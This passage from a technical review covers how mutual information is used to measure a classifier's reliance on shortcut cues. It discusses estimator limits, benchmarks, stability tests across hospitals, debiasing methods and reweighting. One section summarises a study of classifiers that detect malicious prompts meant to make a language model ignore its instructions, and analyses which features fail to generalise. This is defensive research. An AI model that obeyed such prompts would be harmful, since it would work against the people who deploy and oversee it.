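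The guarantee requires a reliable value for H(C), which is easy to get by counting when the cue is yes-or-no. Conditional mutual information is harder to estimate because it is a difference between two entropies, I(f;C|S) = H(C|S) − H(C|f,S). If S is so complicated that both terms require a trained predictor, the cross-entropies overestimate both entropies, and their difference may be too high or too low. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2018) nevertheless recommends a difference of two cross-entropies for measuring large amounts of information, because it proves that no method can guarantee a large lower bound.

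### The limit on guarantees

Suppose a method takes N samples and returns a number that is below the true mutual information at least 99% of the time, whatever distribution the samples come from. McAllester and Stratos proved that, for N of at least 50, this number is at most

2 ln N + 5 nats

with a probability of at least 96%. For 10,000 samples, the limit is 23.4 nats, or about 34 bits.

A simpler version of their proof concerns the divergence of a distribution P from another distribution Q, when we know P exactly but have only N samples from Q. Consider a mixture that draws from P with probability 1/N and from Q otherwise. It gives every outcome at least 1/N of its probability under P, so the divergence of P from the mixture is at most ln N. But there is at least a one in four chance that all N samples from the mixture come from Q, in which case they look exactly like samples from Q.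 So a method that often reported more than ln N for Q would also do so too often for the mixture, where it would be wrong. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) restates the consequence, which is that the number of samples needed for a guarantee grows exponentially with the information.

This contradicts a theorem in the original MINE paper that a moderate number of samples is enough. McAllester and Stratos traced the contradiction to a misapplied inequality in the theorem's proof.

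The limit applies to guarantees that hold for every distribution, so an estimate may exceed it and still be close to the truth. Foresti, Franzese and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation*, tested MINDE, an estimator based on diffusion models. They used 100,000 samples, for which the limit is 28 nats. For variables with bell-shaped distributions and a true value of 128 nats, MINDE's estimate was about 100. When they transformed the same variables to have uniform distributions, which doesn't change the mutual information, the estimate was only about 50. Someone who didn't know the true value couldn't tell from the estimate alone which case applied.

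The limit is not an obstacle to measuring reliance on a yes-or-no cue, since the true value is at most 1 bit. The limit matters when researchers want to measure how much information a network's internal representation retains about the whole image.

### When the true value is infinite

In many networks, the mutual information between input and output isn't a useful quantity to estimate. Suppose the input is a continuous brightness and the output is a probability that rises smoothly with it, without any randomness. The brightness then determines the probability exactly. If the probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and we sort them into ten equal bins, the mutual information between the brightness and the bin is log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits. With 100 bins it is 6.64 bits, and with 1,000 bins it is 9.97 bits. It grows without limit as the bins get smaller, so the mutual information between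 the brightness and the exact probability is infinite.

Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, explain that the same is true of the hidden layers in a deterministic network with a continuous input and smooth, strictly increasing activation functions. If the input has only finitely many possible values, the mutual information is finite, but it equals the entropy of the input whatever the network has learned, because different inputs almost always produce different activations.

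Researchers had nevertheless published curves of this quantity rising and falling during training. *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (2017) used 4,096 equally likely inputs and divided each neuron's activation into 30 bins. The true value was therefore 12 bits throughout training, and any change in the curve came from the binning. Goldfeld and colleagues showed that the binned value measures how tightly the network clusters its representations of different inputs. This clustering is a real property of the network, but the number of bits depends on the bin width. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reported different curves for the same network with fixed bins and with bins that adapted to the activations.

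Goldfeld and colleagues made the mutual information finite by adding random noise to every hidden neuron, during both training and measurement. On handwritten digits, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 hardly changed the number of errors (51 instead of 50), but a standard deviation of 0.5 increased it to about 2,200. The mutual information still depends on how much noise they add, and estimating it takes many samples. In one small network, their theorem required four billion samples to guarantee an error below about 0.8 nats, although the estimate was already stable at four million.

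Another remedy is to use networks that calculate with low-precision numbers. *Information Bottleneck* (2021) computes the mutual information exactly in these networks, which is possible because they have few enough internal states. Theorists can also bound the information in infinitely wide networks.

Most measures of reliance avoid the problem. The mutual information between a representation and the class is finite because there are only finitely many classes, as *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (2020) notes. It is also finite for yes-or-no cues. For a continuous cue such as brightness, the investigator can use the classifier's decision or a label drawn from its output probability. In the brightness example, the decision at a threshold of 0.5 gives 1 bit, and the drawn label gives 0.279 bits.

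### Tests on data with a known answer

A July 2026 benchmark by Foresti and colleagues compared seven estimators on data with known mutual information. On artificial distributions with one to three dimensions and true values from 0 to 10 nats, the nearest-neighbour methods were more accurate than the neural methods MINE, InfoNCE and NWJ, especially when the true value was high. They also needed less time and memory. Extra data soon helped the neural methods little. With a medium-sized network, InfoNCE's average error fell from 3.07 nats with 100 samples to 1.20 with 1,000, but only to 1.07 with 10,000.

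The researchers then made pairs of real images that shared only their class. They used 50,000 pairs of handwritten digits as raw pixels, and pairs of CIFAR-10 photographs, each compressed by a trained network into a short list of numbers. With ten equally common classes, the true value is 3.32 bits. The table shows the errors, converted to bits.

| Error in bits | Digits, raw pixels | Photographs, 16 numbers | Photographs, 512 numbers |
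| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KSG | Too slow | 0.00 | Too slow |
| WKL (nearest neighbours) | Too slow | 3.32 | Too slow |
| MINE | 0.58 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| NWJ | 1.96 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| InfoNCE | Too slow | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| MINDE, conditional version | 0.74 | 0.17 | Unstable |
| MINDE, joint version | Unstable | 9.38 | Unstable |

Foresti and colleagues conclude that no method is best in every case and recommend compressing the data before estimating. WKL's error equals the true value in every test on the 16 numbers, so it apparently always returned zero. The other methods' excellent results come from an easy case, because a network trained to recognise the ten classes has already separated them. A scanner mark that the network encodes only faintly would probably be harder to measure.

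Abdelaleem and colleagues found that the number of samples needed depends less on how many dimensions the data have than on how many hidden dimensions connect the two variables. They generated pairs of 500-dimensional points that shared 4 bits through ten hidden dimensions, and recovered nearly the correct value from only 256 pairs. When the same 4 bits were spread over 100 or 500 hidden dimensions, even 100,000 pairs were not enough.

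To prevent memorisation, they stop training when the estimate on held-out pairs is highest, and report the estimate on the training pairs at that point. With the division into parts described earlier, this gave 3.13 ± 0.12 bits for 16,384 pairs of handwritten digits, with one digit in each pair covered in noise. The true value was again 3.32 bits. They used InfoNCE, which was too slow in the 2026 benchmark, but made it much faster by using a network that processes the two images separately. So you can't tell much about how well a method will perform from its name.

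For noisy CIFAR-10 photographs, Abdelaleem and colleagues' estimate was still rising at around 100,000 samples when they trained the whole network from scratch. With a pretrained image network, it quickly settled at about 3 bits. They treat this as an empirical ceiling, but nobody knows the true value for these photographs. They also acknowledge that an unsuitable network can produce a straight line and still give a wrong estimate.

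### Bounding the information in a feature

Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers*, don't estimate the information at all. They train a classifier whose measurable error rates put a lower bound on it. The system has three parts:

1. Merlin selects a small part of the input, called a feature, that should lead to the correct class.
2. Morgana selects a feature from the same input that should lead to the wrong class.
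3. Arthur receives one feature without knowing who selected it, and names a class or answers "don't know".

Training with Morgana addresses the private code that can arise in L2X, such as one grey patch for "ill" and another for "healthy". Both patches are present in every image, so Morgana can select the wrong one and fool Arthur. Training then pushes Arthur to stop accepting grey patches as evidence.

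Let ε_c be the share of inputs for which Arthur fails to name the correct class from Merlin's feature, and ε_s the share for which Morgana makes him name the wrong one, each taken for the class where it is higher. The precision of Merlin's features is the probability that another input containing the same feature belongs to the same class. For equally common classes, the theorem is

precision ≥ 1 − ε_c − rε_s / (1 − ε_c + rε_s), with r = κ/α.

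The features then provide, on average, at least 1 − H(precision) bits of information about the class, as long as the bound on the precision is above 0.5. Here H(precision) is the entropy of a yes-or-no variable whose probability of "yes" is the precision.

Suppose ε_c is 5% and ε_s is 2%. If r is 1, the precision is at least 0.929 and the features provide at least 0.632 bits. The guarantee falls to 0.233 bits when r is 10 and disappears when r is 50. So the result depends heavily on two quantities that are hard to measure.

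The quantity α compares Morgana's success at finding misleading features with Merlin's success at finding helpful ones. If Morgana is a weak searcher, a low ε_s proves little. The quantity κ is high when features are spread over many inputs in one class but concentrated in a few inputs in the other. In an example by Wäldchen and colleagues where κ is 6, one class has six pictures of a different fish each and one picture of six fruits. The other class has six pictures of a different fruit each and one picture of all six fish. Every fish and every fruit appears once in each class, so none of them provides any information about the class. Yet if Arthur takes a fish to indicate the first class and a fruit the second, he is right about six of the seven pictures in each class, and Morgana can fool him only on the seventh.

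Wäldchen and colleagues can't confirm that κ is small in real datasets. They assume both quantities are moderate, and the theory also requires two classes and a definite correct class for every input. In tests on pairs of handwritten digits, the bound was always below the measured precision. It was close to it for large features and far below it for very small ones.

They also trained a system on census data to accept only men, and penalised Merlin for revealing a person's sex. They had removed marital status and family relationship from the data, since these can reveal a person's sex without any code between Merlin and Arthur. Without Morgana, Merlin signalled the sex by selecting education for men and working hours for women. When they required Arthur to withstand Morgana at least 90% of the time, Merlin revealed the sex unless the penalty was heavier, in which case accuracy fell to 45%.

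A hospital can't use the method to audit a classifier it already has, because the guarantee applies only to a system in which Arthur decides from the selected feature. The guarantee also doesn't distinguish a lesion from a scanner mark, since both carry information about the diagnosis.

### What a study has to report

For yes-or-no cues and decisions, a study should publish the counts. Readers can then recalculate I(f;C) from four counts and I(f;C|S) from eight, including the shuffled baseline and the interval.

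For anything more complicated, readers need to know whether the output is a probability, a decision or a sampled label, whether the result is in bits or nats, and how many independent cases it is based on (a thousand images of fifty patients are not a thousand independent cases). They also need the settings that can determine the result: the number and edges of the bins, the number of neighbours and the treatment of duplicates, the batch size, or the amount of noise. For a trained estimator, the study should describe the network, the stopping rule and which data it held back.

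The study should report its estimate alongside the shuffled baseline, the estimate from half the data, and an interval, and explain how the researchers calculated the interval. The most convincing check is to run the same procedure on artificial data with the same number of cases and dimensions and a known answer. If the estimator returns 0.06 bits for a cue known to be useless, readers can judge how much of a 0.08-bit result for the scanner mark could be estimation error.

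## Can a measure show that a cue will generalise?

Even if hospital A has estimated every quantity perfectly and knows that its classifier copies the scanner mark, it can't tell whether the classifier will work at hospital B. The mark might be unrelated to illness at hospital B, as in the running example, or related to illness exactly as at hospital A. The classifier's AUC would be 0.5 in the first case and 0.95 in the second.

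Hospital A's images, diagnoses and classifier are the same in both cases, so any measure computed there, including information flow and unique information, has the same value in both. A measure from one distribution can show that a classifier uses a cue, but not whether the cue generalises, which depends on several distributions. More images from hospital A wouldn't help, nor would adding or removing marks in the images, which only reveals more about the classifier.

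In practice, people use outside knowledge to judge whether a cue will generalise. A radiologist knows that scanner marks are not symptoms and expects their relation to illness to differ at other hospitals. This is often a good reason to distrust the mark, but it is a belief about other hospitals that nobody can derive from hospital A's data.

### Two tests of stability

With images from several sites, an investigator can test whether a cue's relation to the class is stable. Let E be the site an image comes from. The two usual tests are

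I(Y;E|C) = 0,

I(C;E|Y) = 0.

A lesion passes the first test if patients with a visible lesion are equally likely to be ill at every site, and the same is true of patients without one. It passes the second if ill patients are equally likely to have a visible lesion at every site, and the same is true of healthy patients. *Handling Distribution Shifts on Graphs* (2022) calls the first test "invariance" and writes it as a Kullback-Leibler divergence between the class probabilities with and without knowledge of the site. *An Information-theoretic Approach to Distribution Shifts* (2021) calls the first test "sufficiency" and the second "separation".

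The lesion in the running example passes the second test because it is visible in 85% of ill patients and 15% of healthy ones at both hospitals. It fails the first because the disease is less common at hospital B. A visible lesion multiplies the odds of illness by 0.85/0.15 = 5.67 at either hospital. At hospital A, the odds start at 1 to 1, so the probability of illness rises to 0.85. At hospital B, the odds start at 1 to 9, so the probability rises to only 0.386.

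The chain rule of mutual information connects the two tests:

I(C;E|Y) + I(Y;E) = I(Y;E|C) + I(C;E).

Both sides equal the information that the cue and the diagnosis together carry about the site. If half of the images come from each hospital, the values for the lesion are 0 + 0.147 = 0.084 + 0.063 bits. I(Y;E) is above zero whenever the disease is more common at one site. In that case, a cue can pass both tests only if it carries as much information about the site as the diagnosis does. A cue that always matched the diagnosis would meet this condition, but an imperfect one normally doesn't.

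The table shows both tests for both cues, first with hospital B's real patients and then with a version of hospital B where half the patients are ill.

| Bits | Lesion C | Mark S |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First test, 10% ill at hospital B | 0.084 | 0.072 |
| Second test, 10% ill at hospital B | 0 | 0.131 |
| First test, 50% ill at hospital B | 0 | 0.151 |
| Second test, 50% ill at hospital B | 0 | 0.357 |

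In the first row, the shortcut looks slightly more stable than the core cue, so an investigator who relied on the first test alone would trust the wrong cue.

Which test is better depends on whether the cue is a cause or an effect of the disease, so the investigator has to know something about that before choosing. The second test suits the lesion because the disease causes the lesion, and a change in how many people are ill doesn't alter what the disease does to tissue. Smoking, however, contributes to the disease, so if it is equally dangerous in two cities but more common in one, it passes the first test and fails the second.

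A useless cue, such as one that appears in every image, can also pass the second test. *Handling Distribution Shifts on Graphs* therefore also requires the cue to carry as much information about the class as possible. A cue that passes at two hospitals may still fail at a third.

### How much a shortcut adds to the error

If we know that a cue is useless at the new site, we can calculate how much harm it does there. Tanaka and colleagues split a model's error at deployment into the error the model would have without the cue's influence and the variation that the cue causes.

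Let f(C,S) be the classifier's probability of illness, and let Y be 1 for ill patients and 0 for healthy ones. Average the output over the mark, using the frequencies at the new site:

f̄(C) = E[f(C,S) | C].

The error f − Y is the sum of f − f̄ and f̄ − Y. Squaring and averaging gives

E[(f − Y)²] = E[(f̄ − Y)²] + E[(f − f̄)²] + 2E[(f − f̄)(f̄ − Y)].

To see that the last term is zero, consider only the patients with a given value of C. Among them, f − f̄ varies only with the mark, and f̄ − Y varies only with the diagnosis. If mark and diagnosis are independent in this group, the average of the product is the product of the averages, and the average of f − f̄ is zero by definition. What remains is

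E[(f − Y)²] = E[(f̄ − Y)²] + E[(f − f̄)²].

The second term on the right is positive whenever the mark changes the output, so reliance on a useless cue always increases the error. For the ideal classifier from hospital A, the squared error at hospital B is 0.0981, of which 0.0275 comes from the mark and 0.0706 would remain without the mark's influence. Estimating the mark's part requires only the cues and outputs at hospital B, not the diagnoses.

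The result assumes that the loss is squared error, that all averages are taken over the new site, and that I(Y;S|C) is exactly zero there. With cross-entropy, the exact split no longer holds, though averaging out a useless mark still can't increase the loss. The third assumption matters most, because if the mark still carried some information at hospital B, the cross term could be negative and relying on the mark could reduce the error. Tanaka and colleagues acknowledge that the features in their experiment don't meet this assumption as a whole, because they also carry information that stays valid.

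The "error without the shortcut" is also easy to misread, because it is the error of the same classifier with the mark averaged out, not that of a classifier that never learned the mark. For the classifier that copies the mark, the split is 0.1400 = 0.0925 + 0.0475. The first term is the error after averaging out the mark, which leaves a classifier that gives every patient a probability of 0.05. A classifier that made the best use of the lesion at hospital B would have an error of 0.0669, so the second term includes only part of the extra error from learning the mark instead of the lesion.

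Training without the mark does not guarantee a lower error either. A classifier that learned only the lesion at hospital A would output 0.85 or 0.15, and its squared error at hospital B would be 0.1275, which is higher than that of the ideal classifier that uses both cues. The lesion-only classifier does worse because its probabilities are still calibrated for a population in which half of the patients are ill. The mark is usually absent at hospital B, and its absence happens to lower the other classifier's probabilities. Correcting the lesion-only classifier for the lower prevalence reduces its error to 0.0669.

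Tanaka and colleagues create a second distribution in which they know what should stay the same. Their models use features of a mathematical function to predict which of two optimisation algorithms will do better on it. Both algorithms search for the function's lowest point using only the order of its values. Stretching the scale of the values unevenly therefore can't affect which algorithm wins, but it changes 23 of the 59 features. A model that used all the features explained 85% of the variance on the original test functions and 23% on the stretched ones. A model that used only the 36 unaffected features explained 45% on both. The first model must have relied on information that the algorithms ignore.

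A further test shows that stability under one change is little evidence of stability under another. Features computed from the order of the values explained 66% of the variance on both the original and the stretched functions. But when Tanaka and colleagues tested the model using these features on types of function missing from the training data, it did worse than always predicting the average.

### Does compression reveal a shortcut?

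*Monitoring Shortcut Learning using Mutual Information* (Adnan, Ioannou and colleagues, 2022) proposes detecting shortcuts during training by measuring I(X;Z), the information that a network's representation Z keeps about the input X. This requires neither data from a second distribution nor domain knowledge. A network that recognises digits by shape has to keep a good deal of information about each image, while one that relies on a small patch can discard nearly everything else. A fall in I(X;Z) during training might therefore indicate that the network has learned a shortcut.

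In their first experiment, a network had to classify handwritten digits as odd or even. The researchers added a small white patch to one corner of every even digit in the training set. I(X;Z) rose and then fell sharply. The loss on clean test images started to increase at about the same point, which suggests that the network learned the digits' shapes before it switched to the patch. A map of the pixels that most affected the output confirmed that the network mainly used the patch.

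They then varied the share of even digits with the patch from 50% to 100%. I(X;Z) settled at a lower value when the patch was more reliable, but there was no comparable sharp fall when the patch was only partly reliable.

The third experiment used celebrity portraits from the CelebA dataset. The researchers selected men with black hair and women with blond hair, and trained a network to distinguish men from women. I(X;Z) levelled off, whereas it kept rising to a higher value on data without this link between hair colour and sex. The researchers measured I(X;Z) on only 100 training images.

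I(X;Z) is infinite or uninformative in most ordinary networks. Adnan and colleagues avoid this problem by using a theory of infinitely wide networks. Across an infinite collection of such networks with random starting weights, the outputs follow a bell curve, which lets the researchers calculate an upper bound on I(X;Z). They plot this bound and interpret only how it changes. They list the restriction to infinitely wide networks as a limitation, and note that researchers still dispute whether compression explains how networks learn in general.

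A more basic difficulty is that any simple cue permits compression, whether or not it generalises. At hospital A, a representation that contains only the mark keeps 1 bit about the image, and so does one that contains only the lesion. The patch experiment has the same problem. If every even digit had a patch wherever the network was used, the patch would generalise, but the training images and the curve would be the same. Adnan and colleagues tested only simple cues that fail on the clean data. To show that compression indicates a shortcut, they would also have to show that an equally simple cue that generalises produces a different curve.

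The method also needs a second training run for comparison. In the portraits and in the digits with an unreliable patch, the sign of a shortcut is a lower value than in that second run. The researchers could make that run because they knew what the shortcut was and had data without it. A hospital that didn't know about the mark would have only one curve and no way to tell whether it was low. A sharp fall may still be a useful reason to inspect a network, since it suggests the network has found something simple.

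### Removing the dependence on a known shortcut

Other researchers use information measures to change what a network learns. *Benchmarking Dependence Measures to Prevent Shortcut Learning in Medical Imaging* (Müller, Fay and colleagues, 2024) compared several such methods, and *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) extended the comparison.

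Most of the methods divide a network's representation into two parts. The first part, Z₁, has to predict the class, and the second, Z₂, has to predict a suspected shortcut. Training minimises

average cross-entropy of the two predictions + λD(Z₁,Z₂),

where D measures the dependence between the parts and λ sets how much it counts. One version of D is a MINE estimate of the mutual information. Another is distance correlation, which is zero only if the two parts are independent. An adversarial classifier achieves something similar with one undivided representation. It tries to predict the shortcut, and the network learns to make that prediction fail. The simplest competitor is rebalancing, which shows the network the rare combinations of class and shortcut more often.

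The 2026 benchmark used three datasets:

- handwritten digits, with 0 to 4 as one class and 5 to 9 as the other, and stroke thickness as the shortcut
- chest X-rays with or without pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), with the patient's sex as the shortcut
- scans of the retina with or without drusen (small deposits), with an artificial filter as the shortcut

The shortcut agreed with the class in 95% of training images and disagreed with it in 95% of images in the hardest test. The table gives the AUC on that test. The percentage after each AUC shows how often a simple classifier could recover the shortcut from the part of the representation meant for the class, where chance is 50%.

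| | Digits | Chest X-rays | Retina scans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No correction | 0.88 (80%) | 0.46 (85%) | 0.74 (84%) |
| Rebalancing | 0.97 (84%) | 0.84 (67%) | 0.90 (80%) |
| Adversarial classifier | 0.96 (59%) | 0.64 (69%) | 0.93 (76%) |
| Distance correlation | 0.92 (64%) | 0.49 (76%) | 0.88 (77%) |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 0.98 (52%) | 0.85 (54%) | 0.98 (55%) |
| MINE | 0.98 (48%) | 0.85 (52%) | 0.97 (53%) |

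Generalisation to the reversed test clearly improved, but only partly because dependence was reduced. On the chest X-rays, rebalancing alone did almost as well as the best methods. In the 2024 benchmark, which used a larger network for the X-rays, MINE had a bigger advantage over rebalancing, with an AUC of 0.877 against 0.798. In both benchmarks, distance correlation alone barely helped on the X-rays.

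The correlation in the training data may explain why. If Z₁ predicts the class perfectly and Z₂ predicts the shortcut perfectly, then by the data processing inequality

I(Z₁;Z₂) ≥ I(Y;S).

With two balanced variables that agree in 95% of cases, the right-hand side is 0.714 bits, so the network can't make the two parts independent without predicting at least one of the variables less well on the training data. Müller and colleagues found a drop of this kind with MINE, whose AUC on X-rays with the same correlation as in training was 0.938, compared with 0.985 for the uncorrected network. Rebalancing removes the conflict by reducing I(Y;S) to zero. It also makes the choice of test less important because, by the chain rule, a representation that satisfies separation also satisfies sufficiency when class and shortcut are independent.

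The percentages in the table show again that a network can encode a cue without using it much. After rebalancing, stroke thickness was slightly easier to recover from the digit network than before, yet the AUC rose from 0.88 to 0.97. Müller and Berens also tested a penalty called maximum mean discrepancy. Combined with rebalancing, it also gave an AUC of 0.97 on the digits, although thickness could be recovered 98% of the time. This penalty compares the overall distributions of Z₁ and Z₂, so it is smallest when those distributions match, even if one part is a copy of the other. Its poor separation of the two parts is therefore not evidence against reducing the dependence between them.

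None of these methods identifies which cue is a shortcut. The researchers chose the shortcut and labelled it in every training image, and Müller and colleagues call this need for labels a key limitation. The tests changed exactly the correlation that the methods had trained the classifiers not to use, by selecting images from the same collections or applying the artificial filter. They didn't include images from new hospitals, where many cues may change at once. The benchmarks show that reducing dependence can remove a known shortcut's influence, once somebody has decided that the cue won't generalise.

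### Holding out whole datasets

A more direct way to study generalisation is to train a classifier on several datasets and test it on one it has not seen. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) does this with classifiers that detect malicious prompts, texts meant to make a language model do something harmful or ignore its instructions. The benchmark contains about 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets. Six of the datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones, so any sign of which dataset a prompt comes from can help predict its class. Such signs are easy to find, as a separate classifier identified the correct dataset for 96.6% of prompts.

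The main classifier adds up weighted activations from inside the language model Llama-3.1-8B. Its AUC was 0.996 when the test prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts, but 0.912 when Fomin held out each dataset in turn.

To find out which features cause trouble, Fomin used a second classifier. It receives features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites the activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Let w be a feature's weight when the classifier trains on every dataset, and w₍ᵢ₎ its weight without dataset i. The feature's retention is

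r = minᵢ w₍ᵢ₎ / w.

If a feature's weight is 2 with all the datasets and falls to 1.8 at the lowest when one is left out, its retention is 0.9. If leaving out one dataset reduces the weight to 0.5, the retention is 0.25. Fomin classified a feature as a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5, as it was for 14 of the 50 most important features.

Fomin then compared the shortcuts with the other 36 features on several measures, including information gain (the mutual information between the class and whether the feature is active) and how evenly the feature is active across the datasets of malicious prompts. The effect size in the table is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the typical spread within the groups.

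| | Lasting features | Shortcuts | Effect size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Retention | 0.730 | 0.251 | 2.92 |
| Evenness across datasets | 0.454 | 0.146 | 1.10 |
| Information gain | 0.048 | 0.020 | 0.79 |

Fomin used retention to define shortcuts and lasting features, so it is circular to conclude that retention separates them far better than information gain does. Any quantity looks good at separating groups that were formed by splitting that same quantity. For example, if we drew random numbers from a bell curve and split off the lowest 28%, the effect size would be about 2.7.

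The other rows are less circular. Features with lasting weights tend to be active in more of the datasets and to carry more information about the class, though the difference in information gain is moderate. One of the clear exceptions was a feature that was much more common in malicious prompts than in harmless ones but kept only 3% of its weight when a single dataset was missing.

A fair comparison of retention and information gain would calculate both on some of the datasets, then check which better predicts a feature's usefulness on the rest. The closest test in the study removes all 14 shortcuts. Average AUC on held-out datasets with both classes changed by 0.001, though one dataset improved by 2.8 percentage points and another fell by 2.4. Fomin concludes that other features compensate for the missing ones and that the 14 shortcuts don't explain the gap between ordinary testing and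 held-out datasets.

The share of the top 50 features counted as shortcuts also depends on the cut-off. It would be 14% with a cut-off of 0.3 and 56% with 0.7. Low retention doesn't prove that a feature is accidental. If only one dataset contains a certain kind of attack, a feature that correctly recognises that attack may lose most of its weight when that dataset is left out.

Fomin also tried to remove information about which dataset a prompt came from, much as the medical benchmarks removed information about sex. Deleting the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the dataset reduced average accuracy on held-out datasets by 1.75 percentage points. Accuracy rose by 21.4 points on one dataset and fell by 34.4 on another. Deleting 16 random directions had almost no effect. The directions that identify the dataset evidently overlap with those that identify an attack, so deleting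 them also removes information needed to detect attacks. The result is less encouraging than the medical ones, but the test was also harder, because a new dataset differs from the old ones in ways that nobody had labelled.

Even the AUC of 0.912 depends on what the other datasets contain. Two of the datasets, AdvBench and HarmBench, consist of direct requests for harmful content, and their prompts are similar. The classifier detected 71.1% of these requests when Fomin held out one dataset at a time, but 44.6% when both were missing from the training data.

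## Do estimates from one site hold at another?

If hospital A publishes its reliance values for the classifier that copies the scanner mark, and hospital B installs the same program, the values may not hold at hospital B. These measures average over a set of images, so each value depends on both the classifier and the population.

At hospital A, half of the images have the mark, so I(f;S) is 1 bit. At hospital B, only 5% have it. The classifier's output still matches the presence or absence of the mark in every image, but I(f;S) falls to 0.286 bits, the entropy of a mark that appears at that rate.

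The lesion's information about the diagnosis falls too, although the lesion is as reliable a sign of illness as before. Fewer patients are ill at hospital B, so there is less uncertainty to remove. H(Y) is 0.469 bits instead of 1, and knowing whether a lesion is visible reduces it to 0.319 bits, so I(Y;C) is 0.150 bits instead of 0.390.

| Bits | Hospital A | Hospital B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| I(f;S), copies the mark | 1 | 0.286 |
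| I(f;C), copies the mark | 0.309 | 0 |
| I(f;S), requires both cues | 0.630 | 0.049 |
| I(S→f\|do(C)), requires both cues | 0.5 | 0.22 |
| I(Y;C) | 0.390 | 0.150 |
| I(Y;S) | 0.714 | 0 |

The misleading estimate of 0.309 bits for the lesion falls to zero at hospital B because the lesion and the mark are unrelated there. Correct calculations at the two hospitals would therefore lead to different conclusions about whether the classifier's output depends on the lesion.

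Interventional values change as well. For the classifier that requires both cues, suppose an experimenter sets the mark by a fair coin and leaves the lesion as it is. If a lesion is visible, the decision follows the coin, which gives 1 bit. If not, the decision is always "healthy", which gives 0 bits. The information flow therefore equals the share of images with a lesion, which is 0.5 at hospital A and 0.22 at hospital B. It still depends on how common lesions are at each site, even though the coin makes the mark equally common at both.

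Accuracy is a poor guide to any of this. At hospital B, the mark copier is right about 86% of patients, because most patients are healthy and most images have no mark, yet its decisions carry no information about illness. A classifier that copies the lesion is right about only 85%, but its decisions carry 0.150 bits. (Calling everyone healthy would be 90% accurate.)

Predictive power changes most between sites. For the ideal classifier from hospital A, it falls from 0.795 bits at that hospital to 0.016 bits at hospital B. The lesion's SAGE score falls from 0.236 to 0.126 bits. The mark's score falls from 0.559 to −0.109 bits, so the most valuable cue at hospital A reduces the classifier's predictive power at hospital B.

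### What normalising repairs

Dividing by an entropy helps when only a cue's frequency has changed. For the mark copier, I(f;S)/H(S) is 1 at both hospitals.

The same correction doesn't work for the lesion's information about the diagnosis. I(Y;C)/H(Y) falls from 0.390 to 0.321, because the share of uncertainty that a cue removes also depends on how common the disease is. Dividing by H(C) instead gives a larger fall, from 0.390 to 0.198.

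Dividing by H(S|C) also fails for a classifier that uses two cues in combination. For the classifier that requires both cues, I(f;S|C)/H(S|C) falls from 0.5 to 0.22, like the information flow. How much this classifier uses the mark depends on whether the patient has a lesion, so any average over patients depends on how many have lesions.

The full list of this classifier's responses transfers between hospitals better than any average. Adding the mark changes the decision from "healthy" to "ill" if a lesion is visible and has no effect otherwise. This holds at every hospital, and each hospital can weight the two responses by how often each case occurs there. But the list must include every cue that the classifier uses. If the decision also depended on image contrast, and nobody had recorded it, the responses could differ between hospitals.

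### Recalculating and reweighting

The safest way to get a value for hospital B is to calculate it there. For I(f;S), the hospital needs only its own images and a record of which ones have the mark. It doesn't need diagnoses, or to assume that anything is the same as at hospital A. With 400 images, the 95% interval would be about 0.286 ± 0.091 bits, which is fairly wide because only about 20 of the images would have the mark.

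If hospital B can't yet run the classifier, hospital A can reweight its own images to imitate hospital B's. Each combination of cues gets the weight

w(c,s) = p_B(c,s) / p_A(c,s).

Images with a lesion but no mark make up 9.25% of the images at hospital A and 20.9% at hospital B, so each gets a weight of 2.26. Images with both cues make up 40.75% at hospital A and 1.1% at hospital B, so each gets a weight of 0.027. Counting hospital A's images with these weights gives exactly 0.286 bits for the mark copier, but weighting makes the estimate less precise. By the usual rule of thumb, which divides the number of images by the average squared weight, 1,000 images from hospital A give about as much precision as 545 from hospital B.

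Reweighting requires every combination of cues found at hospital B to occur at hospital A too. Otherwise, the formula would divide by zero. Images with the same recorded cues must also be alike in everything else that affects the output, which is doubtful if the hospitals use different scanners.

Predictive power is harder to carry over because it depends on the diagnoses. *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance* (Decker, Thon and colleagues, 2024) describes two cases where reweighting can estimate performance at a new site without new labels. In a covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes, but a given input is as likely to belong to each class as before. In a label shift, the classes become more or less common, but the mix of inputs within each class stays the same.

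For the lesion alone, the change between the hospitals is a label shift. Weighting ill patients by 0.2 and healthy patients by 1.8 gives the correct value of 0.150 bits. But the mark's relation to illness has changed in a way that fits neither case.

| The mark copier at hospital B | Accuracy | Information about illness, in bits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Estimate assuming a covariate shift | 93.6% | 0.119 |
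| Estimate assuming a label shift | 95% | 0.298 |
| True value | 86% | 0 |

Hospital B can't tell from its images alone which row is right. Another hospital could have exactly the same images as hospital B and the same rate of illness as hospital A for each combination of cues. The first row would be true there. The classifier would produce the same outputs there as at hospital B, so only diagnoses could distinguish the two. Decker and colleagues point out that earlier researchers proved it is impossible to estimate performance without labels if the change can be of any kind.

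A classifier's own confidence doesn't solve the problem either. If its probabilities were correct at hospital B, their average entropy would equal its loss. The ideal classifier from hospital A has probabilities that imply a loss of 0.250 bits per patient, but its actual loss is 0.453. A modest number of diagnoses would reveal the problem. For the mark copier, 400 would determine the accuracy to within about 3.4 percentage points, enough to tell 86% from 95%.

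Decker and colleagues propose a method for the case where no labels are available, Explanatory Performance Estimation. It works roughly as follows:

1. It matches the inputs from the new site with those from the old one at the lowest total cost, where pairs that differ more cost more.
2. It changes only some features of a new input back to the values of its old counterpart, and runs the model again.
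3. It uses Shapley values to divide the estimated change in performance among the features.

This could show that dirt on one part of a camera lens is causing a model's bad predictions, but it couldn't show that the mark has stopped predicting illness, because that change is in the diagnoses.
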